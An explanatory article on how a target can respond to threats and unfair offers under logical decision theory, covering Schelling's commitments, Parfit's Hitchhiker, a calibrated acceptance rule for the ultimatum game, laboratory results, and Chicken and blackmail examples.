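# Conceding to threats under logical decision theory without making threats pay

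## Threats, commitments and logical decision theory

In decision theory and game theory, the problem of threats is how an agent (the target) should respond when another agent (the threatener) declares that it will do harm unless its demand is met. Always conceding invites more threats, while never conceding means suffering every threat that is carried out. *Ultimatum Game*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), described an intermediate policy for dividing a sum of money, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, by Mikhail Samin (2024), extended it to threats in general. Both base the policy on logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

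Suppose a customer threatens to sue a shop owner unless she pays him $500 over a trivial scratch on a table. A suit would cost each of them $2,000 in fees and lost time, and he would recover nothing. If the owner pays, she loses $500, and the customer and anyone he talks to learn that the method works on her. If she refuses and he sues, she loses $2,000. According to the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest side effect for the target is that giving in encourages others to extort from her too, which may be why so many people feel that one should not give in.

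In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished threats from warnings by whom the announced act would hurt. Someone who says "I shall do X unless you do Y" gives a warning if X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and makes a threat if X would be worse for both. By this test the customer is making a threat, since suing would leave him $2,000 poorer. If he had a sound claim worth $5,000, he would sue for his own benefit, and telling the owner so would be a warning.

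The economist Thomas Schelling had already drawn much the same distinction in terms of incentives in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), though he called both kinds of statement "threats". A firm that says it will lower its price if a competitor does is only reporting what it would do anyway. A driver who threatens to bump a car that does not yield has no incentive to do it, either before the event or after.

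A threat is a declared intention to do something that harms both sides unless the target complies, adopted to change what the target does. A warning is a statement that the speaker will do what serves its own interest if the target does not comply. The difference matters to the target because a reputation for refusing can discourage threats but does not stop people from acting in their own interest. Some demands, such as a landlord's demand for rent, are hard to classify as either.

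### Credibility and commitment

Game theorists analyse a threat by starting from its last step. Wolfgang Schwarz explains this method, called backward induction, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. One works out what the last player to move would choose, then what the player before would choose expecting that, and so on back to the first move. In the shop, the last move belongs to the customer after a refusal. Suing would cost him $2,000 and dropping the matter would cost him nothing, so he would drop it. The owner foresees this and refuses. The customer's threat is not credible, and because he foresees the refusal, he has nothing to gain by making it.

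In another pair of plans, the customer threatens and will sue if refused, and the owner pays. Given his plan, she does better to lose $500 than $2,000, and he gets $500 without having to sue. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on the customer's plan to sue after a refusal, which he would not carry out if she did refuse. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain best responses to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. Under that requirement, the owner refuses to pay.

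This verdict is not very secure, because backward induction requires each player to keep trusting the other's reasoning whatever has happened so far. Schwarz shows how odd this can become in a long game, where a player who has just seen the other depart from the predicted moves must still expect the other to follow them for the rest of the game. A customer who has gone to some trouble to make a threat has already done something pointless according to the analysis, so the owner may reasonably wonder whether he will be sensible about the lawsuit.

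He can also remove the doubt by changing his own incentives. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000, and a seller who knows both facts. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal to pay more than $16,000 is no longer a bluff. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to take it. Schelling argues more generally that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself", and that having fewer options can be an advantage. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later account of how he came to the idea, he recalled seeing it confirmed repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

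A binding restriction like this on one's own later choices is a commitment, and it affects others only if they believe it. The buyer's bet does nothing if the seller never hears of it. It also fails if the seller has already committed himself to $19,000. The seller may also be able to undo the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

The same device can make the customer's threat credible. Suppose he signs a contract under which he forfeits $3,000 if he drops his claim without payment. If the owner refuses to pay, he now loses $3,000 by dropping the claim and $2,000 by suing, so he would sue. Reasoning backwards from this, the owner pays, because she would lose $500 by paying and $2,000 by refusing. Paying is now the subgame-perfect response. The contract costs the customer nothing, because the owner pays and he never has to sue. Schelling observed that a threatener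 is less likely to have to carry out a threat when it is more certain that he would do so if refused.

A threatener can also make a threat credible without a contract, by staking his reputation on following through or by handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on it. Appearing mad can also help. In Schelling's example, a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the methods into reducing one's freedom of action, altering future payoffs and manipulating risk. He also rejects the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling's counterexample is a driver who threatens to smash his new car into another driver's old one, which may work if the other driver believes him.

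Targets can bind themselves as well. They can do the forbidden thing before the threat arrives, share the risk with others, or make themselves impossible to reach. Parfit gives an extreme example called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber says he will shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The man expects the robber to kill the family as witnesses even if he complies, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, then begs the robber to go ahead. Threats and torture can no longer move him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

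But the drug works only because the robber has not yet committed himself to shooting. Schelling insists that a target must show obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, because afterward it is too late. On the standard analysis, a shop owner who took no precautions and now faces a signed contract can do no better than pay, and the customer signed it because he could predict this.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

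Decision theorists have argued over whether someone like the owner could benefit from a commitment she never made, largely through another of Parfit's cases, which involves a promise instead of a threat. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward, payable at his home, for a lift. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can see this in his face, and the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

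*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts figures on the case, now called Parfit's Hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is dying, and being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether the hitchhiker should pay once she reaches the city.

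Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. Once she is in the city, the ride is over and paying cannot cause it, so a CDT agent keeps her $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. The two theories can disagree because an act may be good evidence of something it does not cause, but in the city they agree. The EDT agent already knows that she got the ride, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer, and she keeps the money too. Both agents can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost always leave them there.

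In functional decision theory, the version of LDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out, the agent instead asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, though neither causes the other's answer. The driver made her judgement by working out what the hitchhiker's reasoning would conclude in the city. When the hitchhiker imagines that reasoning ending in "keep the money", she must also imagine that the driver foresaw it and drove off without her, so she pays.

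An agent who pays does much better in expectation. If the driver judges both honest and false promises correctly 99% of the time, an agent who pays loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and the equivalent of $1,000,000 in the remaining one, an expected loss of $10,990. An agent who does not pay has an expected loss of $990,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

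The act is strange because the hitchhiker pays for a ride she has already had. To do so she must be updateless, which means that she follows the policy she would have chosen before learning what she now knows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes that turn causal decision theory into functional decision theory. The agent selects a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and she uses a logical notion of dependence instead of a physical one. When the driver inspects the hitchhiker's disposition, the choice of a rule mostly explains why she pays. The logical notion is essential when two agents reason alike but have no contact.

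Defenders of causal decision theory agree that the paying hitchhiker ends up better off. A CDT agent who foresaw being stranded in the desert would sign a contract to pay. Some causal decision theorists accept that it can be rational to bind oneself today to an act that will be irrational tomorrow. Parfit similarly holds that the stranded man would do well to become trustworthy, but that this does not show that keeping the promise is rational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Precommitment takes foresight and often money, but their agent needs neither. The two sides disagree about whether "rational" describes a single act, judged from the agent's current situation, or the policy that produces the act. The second reading is the useful one for a target who wants to know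 how to fare well against other people, provided that they really can predict her.

That proviso has an everyday parallel. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging the agent by reputation. A more serious weakness is the lack of a formal account of reasoning from impossibilities. A decision procedure yields its output by logical necessity, so asking what would follow if it yielded another is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. Six years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* still said that the approach would need a formal theory of logical causality. Claims about what LDT agents would do under threat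 therefore rest on informal argument rather than proof.

### Three policies

The hitchhiker's reasoning also applies to the shop owner. The customer signs his contract because he expects her to give in, just as the driver gives the lift because she expects payment. An owner who follows LDT treats the customer's expectation as depending on her decision, even after he has signed. Her decision should then depend on how each possible policy would affect the people who might threaten her. A policy is exploitable if others do better against it by threatening or by making unfair demands than by dealing fairly.

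Always conceding is exploitable because the customer gains $500 each time he makes a threat. Flat refusal, the policy of never conceding to a threat or an unfair demand, is not exploitable, since a customer who threatens a known refuser gains nothing or loses $2,000. Parfit calls a person with this disposition a threat-ignorer. But some threateners misjudge their target or have already committed to carrying out the threat, and the owner loses $2,000 each time one of them does.

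Calibrated concession, which Samin extended from Yudkowsky's policy, means conceding with a probability just low enough that the threatener expects to end up with less than if it had not threatened. Under this policy, as under flat refusal, the owner will sometimes turn the customer away even when paying $500 would save her $2,000. A CDT agent would do that only if she had bound herself in advance, but an LDT agent can do it without a contract of her own.

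## A single unfair offer: the ultimatum game

The simplest use of calibrated concession is in responding to a single unfair offer of money. In the ultimatum game, two strangers have one chance to divide $10. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If she accepts, each gets the share he named, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder offered $1 is in much the same position as the shop owner facing the customer's threat.

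Yudkowsky treats the game as a simplified version of any bargain in which neither side can go elsewhere. Suppose the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. A sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of gains for the two to share. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the owner a tenth of those gains, like offering $1 out of $10 in the ultimatum game.

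### Why an agent might refuse money

A CDT responder accepts the $1 because the offer is already fixed and accepting it makes her a dollar richer. An EDT responder also accepts. Once she has seen the offer, her answer gives her no further evidence about what she will be offered, so refusing would only lose her a dollar. A proposer who knows he faces either of them offers $1 and keeps $9.

Backward induction gives the same answer, but it has to rule out many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less, and the proposer offers $5. This is a Nash equilibrium because he would get nothing if he offered less, and no other plan would get her more than $5. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that the same construction works for every split, including one in which the responder holds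 out for $9. But a responder who faced an offer of $1 would gain by accepting it. Her plan to refuse is not credible, for the same reason that the customer's plan to sue was not, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer keeps nearly everything.

An updateless LDT responder also considers how her policy affects what the proposer offers, even after she has seen the offer. Refusing $1 costs her a dollar each time, but a proposer who foresees the refusal offers more. If proposers always foresee it, she never has to refuse.

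This reasoning does not by itself favour an equal split. If the proposer follows CDT and can predict her answers, and offers are in whole dollars, her best policy is to refuse anything below $9. He then offers $9, the least she would accept, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. To get the same advantage, a CDT responder has to commit herself beforehand. The forum post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the example of one who is about to play for $100 and promises a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99.

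When both players follow LDT, each might try to hold out for $9. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has formally derived what they would do. He suggests informally that each player treats some division as fair and responds to departures from it in a way that makes them unprofitable. An equal split is the obvious candidate in this game, though the fair division may be hard to find in other situations.

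### The acceptance rule

Flat refusal, or refusing every offer below $5, already makes unfair offers unprofitable, but it leaves no room for disagreement about what is fair. If the responder thinks her fair share is $5 and the proposer thinks it is $4.99, they lose the whole $10 over a cent. The responder would therefore like to accept low offers as often as she can without making them more profitable for the proposer than a fair offer.

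Suppose the proposer would keep *k* dollars if the responder accepted his offer, and she accepts with probability *p*. His expected payoff is *p* × *k* dollars. A fair offer would have given him $5 for certain, so the unfair offer is worse for him whenever *p* is less than 5/*k*. The rule is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/*k*. If he offers $4, he would keep $6, so she accepts slightly less often than five times in six. The general formula for threats has the same form, with other payoffs replacing the $5 and the zero he gets if she refuses.

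Yudkowsky suggested making "slightly below" precise by raising 5/*k* to the power 1.01. The proposer's expected payoff is then 5 × (5/*k*)^0.01, which is below $5 for every unfair offer and falls further the more he tries to keep.

| Offer | Proposer would keep (*k*) | Threshold (5/*k*) | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Each gets under flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
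| $5 | $5 | 100% | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | 83.2% | $4.991 | $3.33 | $0 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | 71.2% | $4.983 | $2.14 | $0 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | 62.2% | $4.977 | $1.24 | $0 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | 55.2% | $4.971 | $0.55 | $0 |

The responder accepts more than half the time even when offered only $1, but the proposer still does worse on average than if he had offered $5.

If she accepted with a probability of exactly 5/*k*, he would expect $5 from every offer in the table and have no reason to prefer the fair one. His indifference could cost her a lot, since she would expect $5 if he offered $5 but only about 56 cents if he offered $1.

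The proposer's expected payoff should also fall as his offer becomes less fair. Suppose the responder instead kept it at $4.98 for every unfair offer. A proposer who had settled on an unfair offer, perhaps because he had misjudged what was fair, would do equally well offering $4 or $1, but the lower offer would cut the responder's expected payoff from $3.32 to 55 cents. A declining payoff gives him a reason to make his offer as close to fair as he can.

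The decline in the table is gentle because every refusal destroys $10 and the responder wants to refuse no more often than she must. A proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 expects to lose less than a cent. That deters someone who knows her policy exactly, but it may not deter someone who is guessing. Yudkowsky considers a population that includes some "doves", who accept most low offers. If ordinary responders accept $3 70% of the time and doves accept it 90% of the time, offering $3 becomes profitable once more than one responder in 14 is a dove. With the smaller margin in the table, about one dove in 78 would be enough. A responder therefore has a reason to refuse more often than the formula specifies if strangers cannot read her policy.

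Samin traces the idea behind this rule to a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky proposed that agents accept bargains they consider unfair as long as the other side ends up with less than it would at the fair point. The post did not suggest accepting at random. One commenter nearly arrived at the present rule but set the probability of acceptance at the threshold itself, which left the other side indifferent between making a threat and dealing fairly. The formula on Yudkowsky's 2016 page sets the probability slightly below the threshold.

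Yudkowsky later included the rule in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction, where older children teach it to younger ones who have been dividing 12 jellychips. A child who is offered five, when six would be fair, should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. For an offer of four, the probability should be a little further below 6/8. The teachers insist that a refusal is not a punishment. The children's puzzles sometimes demand more work from one player than from the other, so a low offer may be an honest mistake about who deserves what. Neither child can gain by distorting its estimate of a fair share, so neither has grounds to suspect the other of trying to. As they keep playing, their ideas of fairness converge and they refuse fewer offers.

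Samin's 2024 post quotes this passage and restates the rule for $10. It also covers a proposer who has committed to offering $4 whatever the responder does. The responder should treat him like anyone else who offers $4, because if she always accepted offers from proposers who had committed in advance, other proposers would have a reason to commit too.

The forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the idea at work. Before annual reviews, its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss that they would stay with 100% probability after the best rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company imposed a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll and had to take the author's word for it. Any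 random policy has this practical difficulty, because an observer who sees one decision cannot tell whether it came from the announced odds. A commenter warned that in most other workplaces the announcement would do lasting damage to trust.

### Is the rule optimal?

A reader of Samin's post proposed a neater rule: accept an offer of a fraction *x* of the money with probability *x*. The proposer then expects 10 × *x* × (1 − *x*) dollars, which is highest at an equal split, so this rule is not exploitable either. But it wastes money because the responder refuses more often than she needs to. She accepts an offer of $4 only 40% of the time, instead of 83%. She also refuses half of all fair offers, so even when both players do what they should, each expects $2.50 instead of $5. She could fix this by always accepting $5 or more and keeping the sliding scale for lower offers. A proposer who offered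 $4 would then still expect only $2.40, when anything below $5 would be enough to deter him.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* proposed another sliding scale, meant to win the responder more than half. She accepts with a probability equal to the square of her share. The proposer's best reply is to offer her two thirds of the money, which she accepts four times in nine. Her expected payoff is $2.96, less than she would get by agreeing to an equal split.

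One reply to Samin's reader called Yudkowsky's rule optimal, saying that it accepts with the highest probability that isn't exploitable. This is nearly right, but there is no such highest probability. If the responder accepts with probability 5/*k* or more, the proposer loses nothing by making the unfair offer, so the policy is exploitable. If the probability is below 5/*k*, the responder can always raise it slightly and still stay below 5/*k*.

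But accepting as often as possible does not necessarily earn the responder the most money. A proposer who knows her policy and wants to maximize his own payoff will offer $5 whether she refuses anything less outright or uses the calibrated rule, so she gets $5 either way. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that announcing probabilities cannot get a rational proposer to offer more than a fixed minimum would.

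The rule can therefore earn more than flat refusal only from proposers who do not make this best reply. Some of them misjudge the responder. Others have a different idea of a fair share, or committed to a low offer before they knew whom they would face. If one proposer in ten offers $4 whatever the responder's policy and the rest offer $5, a responder who uses the rule averages $4.83 a game, compared with $4.50 for a flat refuser.

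The same commenter also objected that the rule gives over-optimistic proposers an excuse to try their luck. Someone who would have offered $5 if she refused every unfair offer may gamble on $4 when he hears that she usually accepts it. Each such gambler costs her $1.67 on average, while each stubborn proposer, who would have offered $4 anyway, brings her $3.33. She comes out ahead as long as the rule tempts fewer than two gamblers for every stubborn proposer. At an offer of $1, she gains 55 cents from each stubborn proposer and loses $4.45 to each gambler, so one gambler cancels the gain from about eight stubborn proposers.

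The case for the rule is thus strongest for offers that are only slightly unfair, where honest disagreement about what is fair is also most likely. When an offer is very low, the responder loses little by always refusing, and that policy is easier for a proposer to understand.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have run this game thousands of times since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Güth and Kocher recall that Güth wanted to study the simplest possible form of bargaining, without the face-to-face talk that had complicated earlier studies, and that in 1977 he received 1,000 German marks from a workshop to try it.

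Falk's lecture notes *Bargaining experiments* summarise the results. In 21 pairs, a proposer divided either 4 or 10 marks. No one offered 1 mark or less. The most common offer was an equal split, made by seven of the 21 proposers, and the average offer was 37% of the money. When the participants played again a week later, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers offered an equal split, and responders refused five of the 21 offers, leaving themselves with nothing. Experience had moved the proposers toward the theoretical prediction, but they were still far from it.

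Later experiments have mostly confirmed this. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the sum was larger, but in $100 games that Falk describes, some still turned down as much as $30. One experimenter in Indonesia used sums of up to $100, when annual output per person was about $670, and found that the refusal rate did not depend on the stakes.

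Whether refusals on this scale make low offers unprofitable depends on what the proposer would keep multiplied by how often responders accept. Yudkowsky calculates this using acceptance rates from one study. He also gives approximate rates, read off a graph, for participants who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

| Offer out of $10 | Calibrated rule accepts | Average responders accept | Proposer expects from them | High scorers accept | Proposer expects from them |
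|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Against average responders, a proposer does best by offering $5. He would lose only six cents by offering $4, but a lot by offering $3 or less. Güth and Kocher similarly conclude from the wider literature that responders refuse offers below a third of the total often enough to make them unattractive, and that the most profitable offer is either an equal split or around 40%. The high scorers are slightly exploitable, since they accept $4 so readily that a proposer gains about 57 cents by offering it instead of $5.

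People are also much harsher than the calibrated rule toward very low offers. The average responder accepts $3 only 45% of the time, and so expects $1.35 from such an offer. Following the rule would give the responder $2.14 and still make the offer unprofitable for the proposer. Yudkowsky suggests that this severity may make sense in a world with doves, because a proposer who does not know whom he is facing may hope to find one.

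Güth and Kocher report that most responders consistently refuse lower offers and accept higher ones, so an acceptance rate of 45% mainly reflects different people's minimums rather than individuals randomising. The distinction makes no difference to a proposer who meets a stranger. *Changing behaviour under unfairness* (Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente, 2024) models a population of this kind. Each proposer always makes either a fair or an unfair offer, each responder either accepts everything or refuses unfair offers, and strategies spread when they earn more than the average. If a fair offer gives the responder a share *a* and an unfair one gives her *b*, unfair proposers spread only while the fraction of responders who accept everything is above (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). For offers of $5 and $4 this is 0.5/0.6, or five sixths, the same threshold as in the calibrated rule.

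In the same model, responders who refuse unfair offers never earn more than those who accept everything, so their share of the population keeps shrinking as long as anyone makes unfair offers. Depending on the starting mixture, either the refusers die out first and every proposer makes unfair offers, or the unfair proposers die out first and enough refusers remain to stop them from returning.

It is harder to establish whether human refusals amount to a policy of deterrence. One piece of evidence is that fair offers depend heavily on the responder's power to take away the proposer's share. Falk describes an experiment with the impunity game, a variant in which a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the minimal offer that standard theory predicts. Responders also seem to care about what the proposer could have offered.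 Yudkowsky notes that they are far more likely to accept $2 when the rules prevent him from offering more. A policy aimed at influencing proposers would explain this, because refusing cannot get a better offer from someone who is unable to make one. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain it.

A general preference for fairness does not explain the refusals very well either. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* reports experiments in which people who refused unfair offers were no more likely than others to be generous or cooperative in other games. Yudkowsky thinks people act much as rational agents would if they understood each other's decision procedures. He admits that laboratory subjects have no such understanding, and suggests that they may be following an evolved instinct or relying on a good sense of whom they are likely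 to meet. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities from a habit of protecting one's reputation, which people might carry into an anonymous game even though it does not help them there.

Refusal rates vary between societies, and low offers are profitable where refusal is rare. In a study of small-scale societies that Falk tabulates, responders among the Machiguenga of Peru refused only one of 21 offers, although the average offer was 26% of the money. The refused offer was one of ten low offers of about a fifth of the money. At that refusal rate, a proposer who tried to keep $8 out of $10 could expect about $7.20, well above the $5 from an equal split, though ten offers are a very small sample. Among Kenyan farmers, almost half of responders refused offers of 30%, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*. A proposer who offered them $3 out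 of $10 would get less than $4 on average.

Proposers seem to learn how low an offer responders will accept. In an experiment that Falk describes, groups in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem played ten rounds with the same instructions and equivalent stakes. In the first round, the most common offer in all four cities was 500 units of an experimental currency. By the tenth, it was still 500 in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but had fallen to between 400 and 450 in Tokyo and to 400 in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem had been the most willing to accept any given offer, followed by those in Tokyo.

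## Threats that cost the threatener much or little: Chicken and blackmail

In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer is refused loses only the money he hoped to keep. A threatener who carries out a threat may lose far more, or almost nothing. The size of this loss determines how often a target can concede without making the threat worthwhile.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* uses these payoffs, where the first number in each cell belongs to the first driver:

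| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| First driver goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and standard theory does not favour either. In the third, each driver swerves with a probability of about 95% and expects slightly less than zero. If they instead toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects 2, halfway between 5 and −1, which Samin treats as the fair point. The driver who loses the toss has no reason to back out, because going straight would cause a crash.

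Suppose that one driver commits to going straight instead of tossing the coin, and the other sees this while she can still swerve. (If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they crash.) A CDT agent swerves, because −1 is better than −100, and swerving is also the subgame-perfect response. The commitment then gets the first driver 5 instead of 2. If the second driver follows flat refusal, she goes straight and they crash.

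Under calibrated concession, she swerves with some probability *p*. The committed driver gets 5 with probability *p* and −100 otherwise, so he expects 105*p* − 100. If *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%, this is less than the 2 he would have had from the coin toss. Samin rounds this down to 97%, which gives him an expected payoff of 1.85.

The driver who swerves 97% of the time has an expected payoff of −3.97, about three quarters of it from the 3% chance of a crash. That is far better than the −100 she would get by never swerving, but worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving. In return for the lower payoff, she faces fewer drivers who commit against her.

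Suppose some drivers are stubborn and commit whatever her policy is, while the rest commit only if they expect to gain from it. If she always swerves, everyone commits and she gets −1 each time. If she swerves 97% of the time, only the stubborn drivers commit, and she gets 2 against each of the others. This is better than always swerving as long as fewer than about half of the drivers are stubborn. Never swerving deters the same drivers, but she gets −100 against each stubborn one, so it is worse than always swerving once more than about 3% of drivers are stubborn.

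The 97% figure depends on other drivers knowing her policy very precisely. Someone who believed that she swerved 97.2% of the time would expect 2.06 from committing and would go ahead. If she swerved 95% of the time instead, his expected payoff from committing would be −0.25, and he would go ahead only if he overestimated her willingness to swerve by more than two percentage points. The extra margin lowers her payoff against a stubborn driver from about −4 to about −6, which is probably worth accepting unless she can make her policy very clear.

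### The general formula

The same calculation works for any threat. Let *F* be the threatener's payoff if he deals fairly or makes no threat, *G* his payoff if the target concedes, and *D* his payoff if she refuses and he carries out the threat. If she concedes with probability *p*, threatening is worse for him than dealing fairly when

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*D* < *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* < (*F* − *D*)/(*G* − *D*).

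It is often easier to think in terms of two differences. Let *c* = *F* − *D*, which is what carrying out the threat costs him compared with dealing fairly, and let *g* = *G* − *F*, which is what a concession gains him. Since *G* − *D* is the sum of the two, the condition becomes

*p* < *c*/(*c* + *g*).

In Chicken, the committed driver loses 102 in a crash and gains 3 from a concession, compared with the coin toss, so the threshold is 102/105. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 risks $5 to gain $1, so the threshold is 5/6. The customer who threatens to sue the shop owner would lose $2,000 by suing and gain $500 if she paid, so she can pay slightly less than 80% of the time without making the threat profitable.

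The formula is only for working out whether a threat benefits the threatener, so it leaves out the target's own losses. Those losses determine how much she gains from using it. If she would lose *h* when he carries out the threat and *d* when she concedes, each concession saves her *h* − *d*. Compared with always refusing, the policy saves her *p*(*h* − *d*) on average each time someone threatens her.

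The calibrated threshold depends only on the threatener's gains and losses, but other analyses of threats give the target's losses a larger role. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that extortion works well only if the threatener stands to gain a lot relative to what he could lose, the target has little to gain by refusing compared with what she would suffer, and the threat hurts her much more than it hurts him. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a different approach, in which each coalition tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other side's, so harm to an opponent counts directly.

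### Cheap threats

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 for keeping a secret. Publishing it would cost him $10 and do the target $5,000 worth of harm. She can pay with a probability just below 10/1,010, or slightly less than 1%, without making the threat profitable for him. She then expects to lose about $4,960 each time he threatens her, only $40 less than if she always refused.

The same essay on extortion gives an intermediate example. Alice has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 and cost her $500. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. The essay leaves open what Bob should do. Under calibrated concession, he pays slightly less than a third of the time.

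| Threat | Cost to threatener (*c*) | Gain from concession (*g*) | Threshold | Target expects if she always concedes | Near the threshold | If she always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight in Chicken | 102 | 3 | 97.1% | −1 | about −4 | −100 |
| Suing the shop owner | $2,000 | $500 | 80% | −$500 | −$800 | −$2,000 |
| Pressing Alice's button | $500 | $1,000 | 33.3% | −$1,000 | −$7,000 | −$10,000 |
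| Publishing the secret | $10 | $1,000 | 1.0% | −$1,000 | −$4,960 | −$5,000 |

The rule helps most against threats that cost a lot to carry out. When a threat costs little to carry out, the rule is almost the same as flat refusal, and when it costs nothing, the two are identical. This is because threatening must be unprofitable, so the blackmailer must collect less on average than he spends on carrying out the threat. He spends at most $10 on average, so the target can pay him at most $10 on average, which means paying $1,000 about once in a hundred times.

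Saving $40 is probably not worth the trouble. If the target overestimated the cost of publishing and it was really $5, paying 0.9% of the time would give the blackmailer an expected profit of about $4. Each additional blackmailer drawn in by such a mistake would cost the target nearly $5,000, cancelling the savings from about 125 who would have threatened her anyway. Flat refusal avoids this risk and is easier to explain. In the shop, the owner saves $1,200 on each customer who would have threatened her regardless and loses $800 on each additional one, so she can tolerate a few mistakes.

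A target may do better by making the threat more expensive to carry out. In an extension of the button example, Bob gets a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. If Bob always refuses and Alice carries out her threat anyway, he now loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. But under calibrated concession, he can now pay up to 71% of the time, and his expected loss falls from $7,000 to about $3,900. This benefit depends on Alice believing that he would retaliate, even though retaliating would add to his losses.

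### Bluffs and differences between threateners

The threshold applies when the threatener is certain to carry out his threat after a refusal. Suppose instead that he does so with probability *b* and otherwise backs down at no cost. His expected cost of being refused is then *bc*, and the threshold falls to *bc*/(*bc* + *g*). If there is an even chance that the customer would sue, the owner can pay at most two thirds of the time instead of four fifths. Refusing also costs her less on average, because half the time the customer doesn't sue. If the chance of a suit is 25% or less, refusing costs her no more on average than paying $500, so she has no reason to pay.

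The problem is harder when genuine threats are mixed with bluffs. A customer who does not intend to sue loses nothing if the owner refuses, so he has reason to bluff if there is any chance of being paid. If she cannot tell him from a customer who has signed a contract that would make him sue, the only policy that cannot be exploited is to refuse them both. To treat them differently, she needs evidence that bluffers would find hard to fake, such as the contract itself. The essay on extortion notes that a threatener may show his commitment by carrying out part of the threat, but that this does not work if he could carry it out only long after the conflict is over. It adds that declarations alone are weak evidence, because both sides want to look resolute whatever they intend.

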